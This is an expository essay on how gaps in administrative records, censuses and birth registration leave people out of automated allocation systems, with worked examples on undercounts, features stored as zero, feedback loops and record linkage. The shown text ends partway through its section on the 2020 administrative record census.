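# People Missing from Administrative Records and the Automated Systems That Allocate by Them

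## Who is missing from administrative records

Administrative records are files that an agency creates while running a programme and that someone later reuses for another purpose. Tax returns, benefit claims and clinic visits all produce them. Agencies create them to collect the tax, pay the claim or treat the patient, not to describe a population. But they are large, cheap and already on file, and governments and charities increasingly train statistical models on them to help decide who gets housing, food, money or care. An allocator is an automated system that ranks people or places for such decisions, or divides a budget among them.

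People who are absent from the records can lose out without anyone having decided anything about them. An allocator's coverage gap is the part of the population that it should serve but that its records do not contain. Researchers and officials have proposed four main ways of dealing with this gap: link more files, estimate its size statistically, find people through their acquaintances, or give people without data a separate way to enter the system. Which of these could help a person depends a good deal on why that person is missing.

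### Why people fall outside the files

An administrative record begins when a person has contact with a service. *Advancing cross-sectoral data linkage to understand and address the health impacts* (Pearce, Borschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes health records as a set of encounters: hospital stays, emergency visits, appointments with a family doctor, and prescriptions. People who have none of these encounters are missing from the records, often for reasons that are part of their disadvantage. The paper lists language barriers, services that turn away people who use drugs or have a criminal record, and a lack of identity papers.

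Lacking identity documents is a separate obstacle, because many agencies file people under an identity number. In the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, the reasons adults in low-income countries most often give for having no official ID are the documents required to apply (46%), the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%). At least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to produce a birth certificate to register. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* calls this circular because people need documents to get documents. Around one in three people without an ID told the World Bank's surveyors that they had trouble getting government financial support.

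Agencies also need an address to write to. A person who moves between friends' sofas, or lives in a settlement without street numbers, may enrol once but never receive the first renewal notice. The UN Secretary-General's draft report on the Sustainable Development Goals, *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026), estimates that 1.16 billion people, about a quarter of all city dwellers, live in slums or informal settlements.

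Employment is the other main source of records in rich countries, where employers report wages and pay contributions every month. Informal workers, who have no such records, made up 57.9% of the world's workers in 2025, slightly more than in 2015, according to the same UN report. Some people also avoid being recorded because they fear what an official might do with the information.

### Four conditions of absence

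"Missing" can mean at least four different things.

A child whose parents never registered the birth has *no record*. There is nothing to search for and nothing to correct.

A *thin record* exists but contains too little information for a reliable prediction. Pearce and colleagues point to people who seldom see a family doctor and go to the emergency department when they are seriously ill. These patients' records describe a few crises and almost nothing about the illness that led to them, so a model designed to detect early signs of need has little data to use.

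Other people have a *record that cannot be linked* to the file in use. A man may have years of entries in a homelessness service's database and in a prison's, but if neither is linked to his medical notes, the hospital will have no record of a housing problem. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, such as a misspelt name or the lack of a shared number, but often nobody has arranged the link. Pearce and colleagues note that agencies rarely link housing and justice files with health data as a matter of routine.

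A *wrong record* is complete and linked but contains false information. In Australia, health and death records often fail to identify Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people as such. When a clerk enters an Indigenous man's death under the general population, it is left out of the Indigenous death rate, and Indigenous life expectancy looks higher than it is. Pearce and colleagues cite an Australian analysis of national death data, which found that without extra linkage to establish who was Indigenous, statisticians overestimated Indigenous life expectancy by 2.3 years for men and 2.1 years for women.

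These conditions depend on the file as well as the person. Someone leaving prison might have a thick justice record, a thin medical one and no housing record. The conditions are also hard for an agency to tell apart, since a search can come back empty either because the person has no record or because the search failed to match an existing one.

### Absence in training and absence at the decision

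An allocator uses records at two stages. Its builders first fit a model to training data, which consists of past cases where a person's circumstances and later outcomes are both on file. The agency then runs the model on the record of each person who needs a decision. A person can be missing from the records at either stage, and the consequences differ.

People can be missing from the past cases used to train a model, from the records a caseworker can find, or from both. A woman who arrived as a refugee last year may have a full and accurate file, but hardly anyone like her appears in the training data. The caseworker still gets a score for her, based on what happened to other people, and the screen may not show that it is a poor guide. A man whose ten years of clinic visits are in the training data may have since lost his identity card, so the search for him finds nothing and he gets no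 score. Someone who has never dealt with the agency is missing from both the training data and the search results.

A subtler version of the training problem affects people who do appear in the files. Builders often use past contact with a service to measure need, but contact is a poor measure for the people at issue here. Pearce and colleagues observe that self-harm and non-fatal overdoses often lead to no contact with health services. A model trained on contact will tend to underestimate the needs of people with such experiences, and completing their files today would not correct this.

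### How a correct total can hide large errors

Three terms describe errors in a list meant to cover a population. An *omission* is a person who should be on the list but is not. *Over-coverage* means records that should not be on the list because the person has died, moved away or already been entered. *Net undercount* is the number of omissions minus the number of records that should not be there, usually given as a share of the true population. A negative result is a net overcount.

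The net figure is a difference, so it can be zero even when both of its parts are large. For example, a town of 1,000 people in two districts might have a register of exactly 1,000 names.

| | True residents | Omitted | Wrongly listed | Names on register | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 | 12 | 42 | 630 | 5% overcount |
| South | 400 | 40 | 10 | 370 | 7.5% undercount |
| Town | 1,000 | 52 | 52 | 1,000 | none |

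If the town divides $100,000 between North and South by the number of names registered in each, North gets $63,000 and South gets $37,000. That is $105 per actual resident in North and $92.50 in South, even though the register's total count is correct.

Now suppose that the town hands out help person by person, working down the register. The 52 people missing from the register now matter instead of the net error, and 12 of them live in the district with too many names. Correcting South's total from 370 to 400 would restore its $3,000 but would not add any of its 40 missing residents to the register. Net error therefore matters when a system divides money among places, and omissions matter when it ranks individuals, so a published figure for one can be a bad guide to the other.

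### The 2020 census of the United States

Most benefit registers have no independent check on whom they miss. Some censuses do, so the best measurements of missing people come from censuses. However, a census is meant to count everybody, while a benefit register covers only people who apply. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* describes two checks. The Post-Enumeration Survey interviews a new sample of households and matches the answers to the census. Demographic analysis estimates the population without using the census, from birth and death records, migration estimates and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

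The survey estimated a net undercount of only 0.24% for the country as a whole, or 782,000 people, with a standard error slightly larger than the estimate. Errors were larger for some groups. The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), except for the "Some other race" row and the 2010 rates for renters and homeowners, which come from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*.

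| Group | 2010 | 2020 | Is the change statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | 4.88% undercount | 5.64% undercount | No |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.54% undercount | 4.99% undercount | Yes |
| Some other race | 1.63% undercount | 4.34% undercount | Yes |
| Black or African American | 2.06% undercount | 3.30% undercount | No |
| Children under five | 0.72% undercount | 2.79% undercount | Not stated |
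| Renters | 1.09% undercount | 1.48% undercount | Not stated |
| Homeowners | 0.57% overcount | 0.43% overcount | Not stated |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.83% overcount | 1.64% overcount | Yes |
| Asian | 0.00% | 2.62% overcount | Yes |

The Hispanic undercount more than tripled between the two censuses, a change too large to be explained by sampling error. The 2020 figures are also higher for Black people and for American Indians on reservations, but sampling error could account for those differences. It is safe to conclude that the Bureau undercounted both groups in both censuses, but it is unclear whether it did worse in 2020.

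State population counts were less accurate in the 2020 census than in 2010. No state had a statistically significant undercount or overcount in 2010, but fourteen did in 2020, ranging from a 5.04% undercount in Arkansas to a 6.79% overcount in Hawaii.

The survey found that the census overcounted women aged 50 and over by 2.63%. PRB suggests that some older people were counted twice because they own a second home. People who rent are more likely to be missing from the census altogether.

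Young children are missed because adults leave them off the census form. The adults may not realise that babies count, or the child may live in a crowded, multigenerational household where no one is sure who should list whom. The undercount for this age group is 5.4% by demographic analysis but 2.79% by the survey, and the gap was wider in 2010 (4.6% against 0.72%). The Bureau attributes the discrepancy to differences in method. One plausible explanation is that families who left a baby off the form also failed to mention the baby to the interviewer, in which case the birth records used in demographic analysis are more reliable. PRB notes that, by demographic analysis, under-fives are the only age group whose coverage has worsened in every decade since 1980.

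Net figures also don't show how many people the Bureau missed. When a home seems occupied but its residents return no usable form, the Bureau adds statistical stand-ins called whole-person imputations, which offset omissions just as duplicates do. In 2010 the net error was 0.01%, but PRB reports that there were 16 million omissions, offset by 10 million wrongful inclusions and 6 million imputations. In 2020 there were 18.8 million omissions, or 5.8% of the population, and about 18 million wrongful inclusions and imputations combined.

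Some of those 18.8 million may still have been included in the total through imputation. Imputed entries are good enough for dividing seats in Congress, but they aren't records of actual people, so they are of no use to a system that needs a person's name and history.

Omission rates show a different pattern from net counts for some groups and states. Hispanic people had an omission rate of 10.5% and Black people 10.2%, so the net undercounts in the table understate how many members of each group the Bureau failed to count correctly. Asian people, whom the Bureau overcounted as a group, had an omission rate of 3.5%. Montana had the highest rate of any state, 11.1%, but no significant net undercount. New York had a net overcount and an omission rate of 5.9%.

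The survey samples ordinary households, so it yields no estimate for people in nursing homes, student dormitories or prisons, or for anyone sleeping outside. The Bureau also publishes no survey results below the state level. A city that suspects an undercount in one neighbourhood therefore cannot check it against the published results, although allocators often rank neighbourhoods.

### The worldwide picture

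The United States at least held its census and measured the errors. *Disappearing people* (Espey, Tatem and Thomson, *Science*, June 2025) describes a global decline in census-taking. In the 2015 to 2024 round, 204 countries or areas held at least one census, covering 85% of the world's population, down from 214 and 93% in the previous round. By July 2024, 24 of the 204 had published no results, and those 24 contain roughly a quarter of the world's population. The *SG Progress Report 2026* finds that another 31 countries held no census in the whole decade and attributes this to the pandemic, lack of money and political instability.

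Where countries did hold a census, the errors could be far larger than in the United States. A follow-up survey in South Africa indicated that the 2022 census missed up to 31% of the population. Espey and colleagues also cite a UN Economic Commission for Africa estimate that about one in three Africans went uncounted in the 2020 round, either because a census missed them or because their country did not hold one. Censuses face practical obstacles that also affect administrative records. In a 2024 UN survey of 155 countries, 49% reported difficulty identifying residential addresses and 70% were worried about public trust in the census.

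Most people's official records should begin with birth registration. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) reports that 77% of children under five have a registered birth, up from 75% in 2019, which leaves 150 million unregistered. About 90 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the rate is 51%, and in Eastern and Middle Africa it is only 41%. Botswana registers every birth and Côte d'Ivoire has passed 90%, so poverty and region do not fix these rates. In Asia and the Pacific, the number of unregistered children under five fell from 135 million in 2012 to 51 million in 2024, according to a UN announcement in Scoop's *New UN Report Notes Major Gains In Civil Registration*. Over 50 million more children worldwide have a registered birth but no certificate, so they lack the means to show that the record is theirs.

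About 800 million people of all ages, or one in ten, have no official identification, down from 850 million in 2021 and 1 billion in 2017, according to the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). More than half of them are children whose births were never registered, so this figure overlaps with UNICEF's and should not be added to it. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* reports that coverage of national ID systems in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 70% in 2021 to 80%.

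All these totals are estimates of people missing from the files, so they depend on other sources, which are now under threat. UNICEF's figures rely heavily on household surveys, including the Demographic and Health Surveys, a largely American-funded programme that had covered 90 countries over four decades when the Trump administration terminated it in February 2025. UNICEF's own survey programme, which covers 112 countries, faces an uncertain future as aid budgets shrink. If such surveys lapse, estimates of the number of unregistered children will go out of date.

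More governments are turning to administrative records for the census itself. In the 2010 round, 5% of countries relied on registers alone. Espey and colleagues expect 10% to do so in the 2030 round, and another 18% to combine registers with a traditional count. Turkey moved to a combined method and cut the cost of its census from $48.3 million in 2000 to $13.9 million in 2011, with better and more timely data. But Turkey had reliable registers. In a country where half of births go unregistered, a census drawn only from registers would leave out the same people as the programme files do, so comparing the two would no longer reveal that anyone was missing.

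## How an automated system turns a missing record into no help

Suppose a city has money for a limited number of housing places and a register of people who may need one. For each person $i$ on the register $R$, a model estimates a benefit $\hat{b}_i$, such as the nights of homelessness that a place would prevent. The city sets $x_i$ to 1 for people who get a place and to 0 for the rest, choosing the values that

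$$\text{maximise} \sum_{i \in R} \hat{b}_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in R} c_i x_i \le B,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of helping person $i$ and $B$ is the budget. If every place costs the same, the city simply ranks the register by estimated benefit and works down it until the money runs out.

Some residents are not on the register, so they have no estimated benefit and no $x$, and the sum contains no term for them. A larger budget lets the city go further down the list, and a more accurate model puts the list in a better order, but neither adds anyone to it. Even a budget large enough to reach the registered people with the lowest scores would not give an unregistered resident a place.

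*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares screening more people with predicting more accurately, as ways for an agency to find the worst-off share $\beta$ of a population. The agency can screen a share $\alpha$ of the population, and the value $V$ of its system is the fraction of the worst-off who are screened. In both the paper's mathematical model and its data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, extra screening capacity usually finds more of the worst-off than extra accuracy does. The exceptions are prediction models that explain almost none, or almost all, of the variation in outcomes.

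That is useful advice for an agency choosing between more caseworkers and a better model, but $V$ is only the fraction of the worst-off people in the data whom the agency finds. An agency that screens everybody on file reaches $V = 1$, but if a third of the worst-off have no file, it has found only two thirds of them. In general, the agency finds a fraction $V(1-u)$ of the worst-off, where $u$ is the share of them without a record, and neither more caseworkers nor a better model changes $u$.

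The most obvious way to miss out on help is to have no record for the system to rank. People with incomplete records can also miss out, as can whole districts when people are missing from their totals.

### Unrecorded events stored as zero

Counts in a database usually start at zero. If a patient sees a doctor ten times outside the system that feeds the database, it shows no visits, just as it would for someone who never needed a doctor. A thin record can therefore look like a healthy person's.

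Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, analyze how missing records affect a model. Their example is American health data, where government files hold the medical claims of people on public insurance but not those of the privately insured. They assume each person has true features $z$, such as visits or past convictions, and an outcome that is an exact linear function of them, $y = \alpha + \beta^{T} z$. The agency has only $x$, a copy of $z$ in which each entry is either kept or replaced by 0, with nothing to distinguish these zeros from real ones. The probability that an entry is kept, $m_g$, depends on the person's group $g$.

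Missing records can make a fitted model understate how much need rises with each visit. For example, if 600 patients had no visits last year, another 600 had ten each, and each visit represents one point of need, the true slope is 1. If the file is missing all the visits of 300 patients in the second group, 900 patients appear to have had no visits. Their average need is 3.3, because 300 of them have a need of 10. The other 300 patients have ten recorded visits and a need of 10. A line fitted to these data rises from 3.3 to 10 over ten visits, a slope of 0.67.

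Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Akpinar and colleagues prove that with one feature, distributed the same way in both groups, the estimated slope is never larger in magnitude than the true one. They extend the result to several features, one of them under-recorded. The estimate for that feature keeps the right sign but shrinks more as more entries go missing. The regression shifts the lost weight to fully recorded features correlated with the under-recorded one.

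A second error occurs when the agency uses the model. The 300 patients with lost visits each get a score of 3.3, although their need is 10, and everyone whose visits are on file ranks above them. Using the true slope of 1 would not help, because the input would still be wrong and these patients would score 0.

An agency that serves the top few per cent selects people with extreme scores. Missing information usually makes scores vary less by pulling them towards the middle, so fewer people from the group with more lost entries pass the cut-off, and the group gets too few places. Akpinar and colleagues show that, in their normally distributed model, this always happens at high cut-offs when all the true weights and all the correlations with the feature that has missing entries are zero or positive. The reverse can happen if features are negatively correlated, as visits to a paediatrician and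 visits to an internist would be, but they judge such cases uncommon in practice.

Textbook methods for missing data do badly here because they assume that someone has marked the gaps. Akpinar and colleagues adapted three of them:

- Dropping the damaged feature removes the false zeros along with real differences between people. When they dropped hours worked from a model of income, the model selected too many women, who worked 35.4 hours a week on average against 40.1 for men.
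- Multiple imputation fills each gap with plausible values drawn from the other columns. With no marks to go by, it has to overwrite every zero, including the true ones. On a feature with many true zeros, this reversed the bias and selected too many people from the under-recorded group.
- Dropping every row with a zero does recover the true weights, if the relation is linear and the feature takes more than two values. The resulting model then scores people from incomplete rows, and it increased the disparity because it had not learned to lean on the correlated features.

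Akpinar and colleagues ran their experiments on public data sets, including 2018 census data on incomes in California and COMPAS, a set of records on American defendants and whether they reoffended. They replaced the real outcomes with fitted values from a linear model, so that they knew the truth, and then changed up to 90% of one feature's values to zero in one group at a time. In the census data, erasing education or hours worked lowered the share of the affected group that the model selected, whether the group was men or women, and erasing more values generally lowered it further. Erasing past convictions had the same effect in the COMPAS data.

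Akpinar and colleagues also ran a test on real outcomes, using one American county's records of newborns to predict which children the authorities would remove from their families within three years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar prediction in its Hello Baby programme to decide which families to approach first with offers of voluntary support. When the researchers set the mental and behavioural health fields to zero for mothers without Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The true distortion may be larger, because the original records probably already lacked much of the private care.

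In Allegheny County, most people with thin records have private insurance. They miss out if selection brings an offer of support, but if it brings an investigation, families on public insurance are investigated more. The writer Virginia Eubanks makes this criticism of another Allegheny tool, which screens reports of child maltreatment. The same equations apply to someone whose record is thin because she could not get to a clinic, so she misses out when selection brings a housing place or a nurse's visit.

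Akpinar and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the two errors. For training, they replace the usual loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is, with

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{1}{m}\,\ell(\text{row as recorded}) - \frac{1-m}{m}\,\ell(\text{same row, feature set to } 0).$$

A share $m$ of rows kept their value and a share $1-m$ lost it. Averaging over both cancels the terms with the zeroed feature and leaves the loss on the true features. For prediction, the method replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people who show a zero. Using the overall average for the 1,200 patients, 3.3, changes nothing by itself; the gain comes from using a separate average for each group. If the records lost the visits of 200 members in one group of 600 and 100 members in an equally needy group of 600, a zero should count as 4 in the first group and 2.5 in the second.

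On the COMPAS data, the two corrections together considerably reduced the disparity with no visible loss of accuracy, but they are partial remedies. A patient whose ten visits vanished now has a 4 instead of a 0 but still ranks below everyone whose visits are on file. The agency must also use group membership when it scores people, which many agencies avoid, and it must know $m$. Akpinar and colleagues suggest getting $m$ from an outside source, such as private insurers' claims, or estimating it from the file itself. The estimate assumes that entries vanish at random within each group, but they describe administrative data as a case where entries do not vanish at random. They did not try the corrections on the county births.

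### Service use as a stand-in for need

A model also needs a label, the outcome it learns to predict. Builders often use contact with services, measured by visits, admissions or costs, as a substitute for need.

The best-known case is a care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the system used health costs to measure need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients because they had received less care, so they were less likely to enter the programme for high-risk patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues limited their finding to one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that they later developed a fairer and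 more accurate version. Developers can therefore correct a poor measure of need, provided that the patients have records and someone has measured their illness directly.

Lee and colleagues estimate how much such a label might matter in India. They used a national survey of people aged 45 and over, in which 12.0% of the poorest fifth had an unmet need for health care, against 5.6% of the richest fifth. They trained one model of health care use on all 55,698 respondents and a second on only the 51,277 with no recorded unmet need, then compared the models' predictions for the same people. The second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits and 9.6% more hospital admissions. The gap in admissions was 28.2% among people in poorer households and 1.2% among those in richer ones.

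People without unmet needs differ from everyone else in other ways, which Lee and colleagues say may explain part of the gap, so the gap isn't a clean measure of suppressed demand. When they removed the survey's unmet-need question from the list of predictors, the overall gaps fell to 6.3% and 6.9%. They also discarded 9,169 of the original 64,867 records because at least one answer was missing. This is common in such studies, but awkward in one about people whom services overlook.

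Their ordinary model was still almost perfect by the usual test, predicting 137,488 outpatient visits when respondents had reported 137,301. A health ministry that checked its forecast against recorded use would find nothing wrong, because the visits people needed but never made appear in neither number. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical systems before hospitals adopt them, makes the same point about calibration, which means that predictions match observed outcomes on average. A model can be calibrated on service use within every group and still give the groups with the most unmet need the lowest scores relative to their need.

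*RISED* therefore subtracts each group's average clinical need from its average score, with both on a common scale, and treats a negative result as a warning. This is a better check than comparing predictions with visits, but it depends on an independent measure of need. The framework's example is a count of a patient's diagnosed conditions, which can only include conditions found by someone who examined the patient.

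### Budgets divided by recorded totals

Many allocators divide money or places among areas before anyone looks at individuals. Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 residents, and an agency has records for 980 in A and 800 in B. One in ten recorded residents needs a place in a support programme, compared with four in ten unrecorded residents. The agency has 133 places, enough for half the people in need.

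| | District A | District B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Residents on record | 980 | 800 | 1,780 |
| In need and on record | 98 | 80 | 178 |
| In need and not on record | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| All in need | 106 | 160 | 266 |
| Places, divided by recorded need | 73 | 60 | 133 |
| Places, divided by true need | 53 | 80 | 133 |

District B has 50% more people in need than District A but gets fewer places, 20 short of what it deserves. If unrecorded people were no needier than anyone else, each district would have 100 people in need and deserve 66.5 places, and B would still lose about seven because its records have poorer coverage. The other thirteen or so are due to the higher need among people left out of the records.

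The agency's own statistics would not show this. It has 73 places for 98 known people in A and 60 for 80 in B, so it could truthfully report that it serves about three quarters of known need in each district. But it has places for 69% of all the people in need in A and 37.5% in B. Correcting the totals would move 20 places to B, although who would fill them is a separate question.

American officials used phone-location data during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) checked one widely used source, SafeGraph, which collected locations from about 47 million devices. They used data from North Carolina's polling stations on election day in 2018, because voter files showed how many people had voted at each one, along with their age and race. The files covered 539,607 voters at 558 locations. The researchers subtracted the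 phone traffic that each place would have had on a normal day, then compared the remainder with the number of voters.

Phone data captured a smaller share of visitors at polling places with more voters over 65 and at those with more non-white voters. Coston and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an authority divided supplies such as masks in proportion to phone traffic. The polling places with the oldest and least white voters would get 13% of the supplies instead of the 21% proportional to their turnout, a shortfall of 37%. Those with the youngest and whitest voters would get 33% instead of 25%. The results describe polling places rather than individual voters because the company that supplied the phone data released none on individuals. They also exclude people who did not go to the polls.

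Records that residents volunteer have the same weakness. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of Street Bump, an app Boston used to detect damaged roads through drivers' phones. If poorer residents own fewer smartphones, the city gets fewer reports from their streets and may repair fewer of their roads, a problem Boston aimed to correct. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on complaints to New York City's 311 line, warns that treating such records as an accurate picture of a city misrepresents the people who appear in them least.

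### How gaps grow when a system learns from its own decisions

When an agency helps someone, it creates records such as an interview, a case file and a follow-up note, but it creates none for people it turns away or never meets. The next time it retrains its model, the new data describe the people it already served. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes this pattern in preventive medicine. Patients with complete records are more likely to enter a disease-management programme, which adds follow-up visits to their records, while high-risk patients with sparse records remain outside it.

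Computer scientists studied an early version of this loop among users of commercial products. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a speech recogniser whose makers retrain it on its users' speech. People whom it misunderstands tend to give up on it. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

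$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. In one simulation two groups began at equal size and with similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, the next model fitted the other group slightly better, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group.

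Hashimoto and colleagues also show why starting with groups of equal size offers no protection. If two groups have true values of −1 and 1, and a model must predict one number for everybody, predicting 0 is equally wrong for both. If one group becomes slightly larger, the best prediction moves towards its value, the other group's error rises, and more of that group's members leave. They prove that with a retention rate of $e^{-\mathcal{R}}$, the equal split is unstable, so even the smallest disturbance grows until the model serves only one group.

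The proposed remedy is to train the model to minimise error on the worst-case reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. This kept both groups in the simulations where ordinary training lost one, and it improved minority users' satisfaction with a text-completion tool. The distance has to be $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the data. This is 16 for a group that makes up a fifth of the data and 9,801 for one that makes up a hundredth. For an absent group it is infinite, because reweighting can only change the weight of existing rows and an absent group has none.

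When someone who needs housing stops dealing with a housing agency, it is usually because the agency ended the contact, not because they walked away as they might from an app. Recent work studies this case as a problem of selective labels, in which the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the people it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender who retrains only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows.

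The proof uses an example in which a lender has 100 applicants, all of whom would repay. Ninety are of one type and ten of another, and the lender's first model slightly favours the ten. The lender gives loans to those ten, all of them repay, and the next model favours them as strongly as its settings permit. The other ninety never get a loan, so their repayments never enter the data. If the lender could see all 100 outcomes, the best available model would show no preference and would accept everyone. The applicants in this example do not change in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from recording outcomes only for those who receive loans.

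Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training data. Where an applicant's outcome is unknown, the lender assumes the worst case within a plausible range for that person's chance of repaying. They prove that this limits how far each retraining step can be from the step that full information would give, and that the limit tightens as the range narrows or as fewer people have unknown outcomes. In simulated lending, the method came close to a model trained on every outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a related approach. It uses a second model to fill in the unknown outcomes, allows for that model's uncertainty, and reports similar success in three partly simulated settings.

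Both methods need some data about the person. A rejected applicant has filled in a form, and the lender can use the answers to estimate the likely outcome. Someone who never applied has left neither a form nor an outcome, and a housing or food programme should worry most about this larger group. The results also come from theory and simulation, so they show that such loops can occur and can go far, but they don't measure how fast any real benefit system is losing people.

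### Clerks and fixed formulas

The missing row and the short total come from the records rather than from automation, so an agency that abandoned its model would still have both problems. A clerk with a paper ledger also overlooks people who are not in it, and a grant formula written in 1950 would have given district B the same 60 places.

Fitting a model to incomplete data can slightly help people whose records are missing. The patient whose ten visits are missing from the data scores 3.3 on the fitted line but would score 0 under a fixed rule of one point per visit. The COMPAS experiments had results in the same direction.

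Optimisation also biases a model towards the people who dominate the data, because training minimises average error and a small group contributes little to the average. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show mathematically that standard training can produce a model that captures the majority's traits and neglects those specific to a minority, and that correcting this requires a minimum amount of further training. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned the minority's traits.

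The size of this effect depends on how the groups differ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports simulations in which removing members of one group at random had no effect on the fairness measures until hardly any were left. The relation between features and outcome was the same in both groups, so a model that learned it from one group worked equally well for the other. Removing members selectively, according to a feature that mattered for the outcome, did produce large disparities. Real absences are mostly selective, since people without papers, addresses or formal jobs are not a random sample of the population.

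The other thing automation adds is retraining. A formula stays the same until somebody amends it, whereas an agency may refit a model every few months on data that its own earlier decisions have filtered. The formula's errors persist, but they don't compound in the way that Hashimoto and Valdrighi and their colleagues describe. People can also create such loops without software, as when a police force patrols where it made arrests last year and so records more crime there.

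Unlike a formula or a model, a clerk can see that a man who comes to the desk with an empty file is shivering, or is holding a child who is not on the form. It is hard to tell from records whether clerks use their discretion well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, such as judges, who may act on information that is not in the file and whose decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The data then generally give only a range for how well an algorithm would have done. A single figure requires further assumptions, including that every kind of person had some chance of having their outcome observed. People who never reach the desk have no such chance, so the comparison between clerk and machine leaves them out as well.

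## The case for linking more records

Someone missing from a housing register may still have filed a tax return, seen a doctor or applied for a visa. An agency that could search those files together might find her without waiting for her to answer a survey or fill in a form. Linking files helps most when another agency already has a record of the person, and it can also add detail to a sparse record. It can't help a person no agency has a record of. Its value therefore depends on how many of the people who avoid surveys still deal with government in other ways.

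Many undocumented immigrants in the United States apparently file income tax returns. In *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics*, Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close (2023) built a population count from government files and found that about 63.8% of the noncitizens whose legal status they could not establish had filed. One reason to file is that a return documents residence, which could matter if a future law offers a path to citizenship. The figure covers only people already in the files, so the share among all undocumented immigrants may well be lower.

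Brown and colleagues also point out that the usual population estimates are a weak check on one another because, for people born abroad, they all use much the same evidence. Demographic analysis takes its number of foreign-born residents under 75 from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The Census Bureau weights that survey to match its yearly population estimates, and derives the foreign-born part of those estimates from the previous census and the survey itself. A family that avoids interviewers could be missing from all of these sources, and the sources would still agree. Tax and visa files also contain errors, but of a different kind.

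### How agencies join files

Record linkage means deciding which records in different files belong to the same person. A shared identity number makes this fairly easy. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the US Census Bureau compares each incoming record with reference files, then gives it an anonymous code called a protected identification key. The Bureau treats records with the same key as belonging to the same person.

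Without a reliable ID number, the agency has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, any of which may contain mistakes. The usual method estimates how much more likely each agreement or disagreement would be if the two records belonged to the same person than if they belonged to different people. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Field | Result | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Ratio |
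|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 95% | 0.005% | 19,000 |
| First name | differs | 10% | 99% | 0.10 |
| Postcode | differs | 30% | 99.9% | 0.30 |

If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply to about 500,000. In a file of a million people, the odds against any particular record being the right one start at about a million to one, so the final probability of a match is only about one in three. If the surname were ten times as common, the probability would fall to about one in twenty. People with common surnames are harder to match, and so are refugees whom officials registered with a birth date of 1 January because nobody knew the real one.

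The agency then sets a threshold, treats each pair of records scoring above it as one person, and removes the duplicates. A strict threshold causes more missed matches, which leave one person with two records and make the total too high. Loosening it causes more false matches, which merge two people's records and make the total too low. These errors can cancel out in a national count, but they still damage individual files. For example, a false match may add a stranger's income to a person's file, or a stranger's death record, which causes the system to drop that person.

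The agency must also decide where each person lives. Files can disagree because someone moved or because programmes define a household differently. The National Academies note that a taxpayer can sometimes claim a relative who lives elsewhere, and a tax return may leave out an unrelated adult who shares the home.

The Bureau used linked records cautiously in the official 2020 census, counting 3.8% of occupied homes from them after an interviewer's visit had failed. One of its models estimated the probability that each person on file lived at the address, then gave the household the lowest of those probabilities. If a couple scored 0.95 and 0.90 but their lodger scored 0.40, the household scored 0.40. The method also could not find people in homes missing from the Bureau's address list.

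### The 2020 administrative record census

The Bureau also experimented with counting the whole population from records. Its *Real-Time 2020 Administrative Record Census Simulation* (2023), published in May, combined 31 sources and found 2.3% more people than the census. In August, Brown and colleagues added files that had arrived too late for the first report and found 3.0% more than the census, or 341.6 million people compared with 331.4 million.

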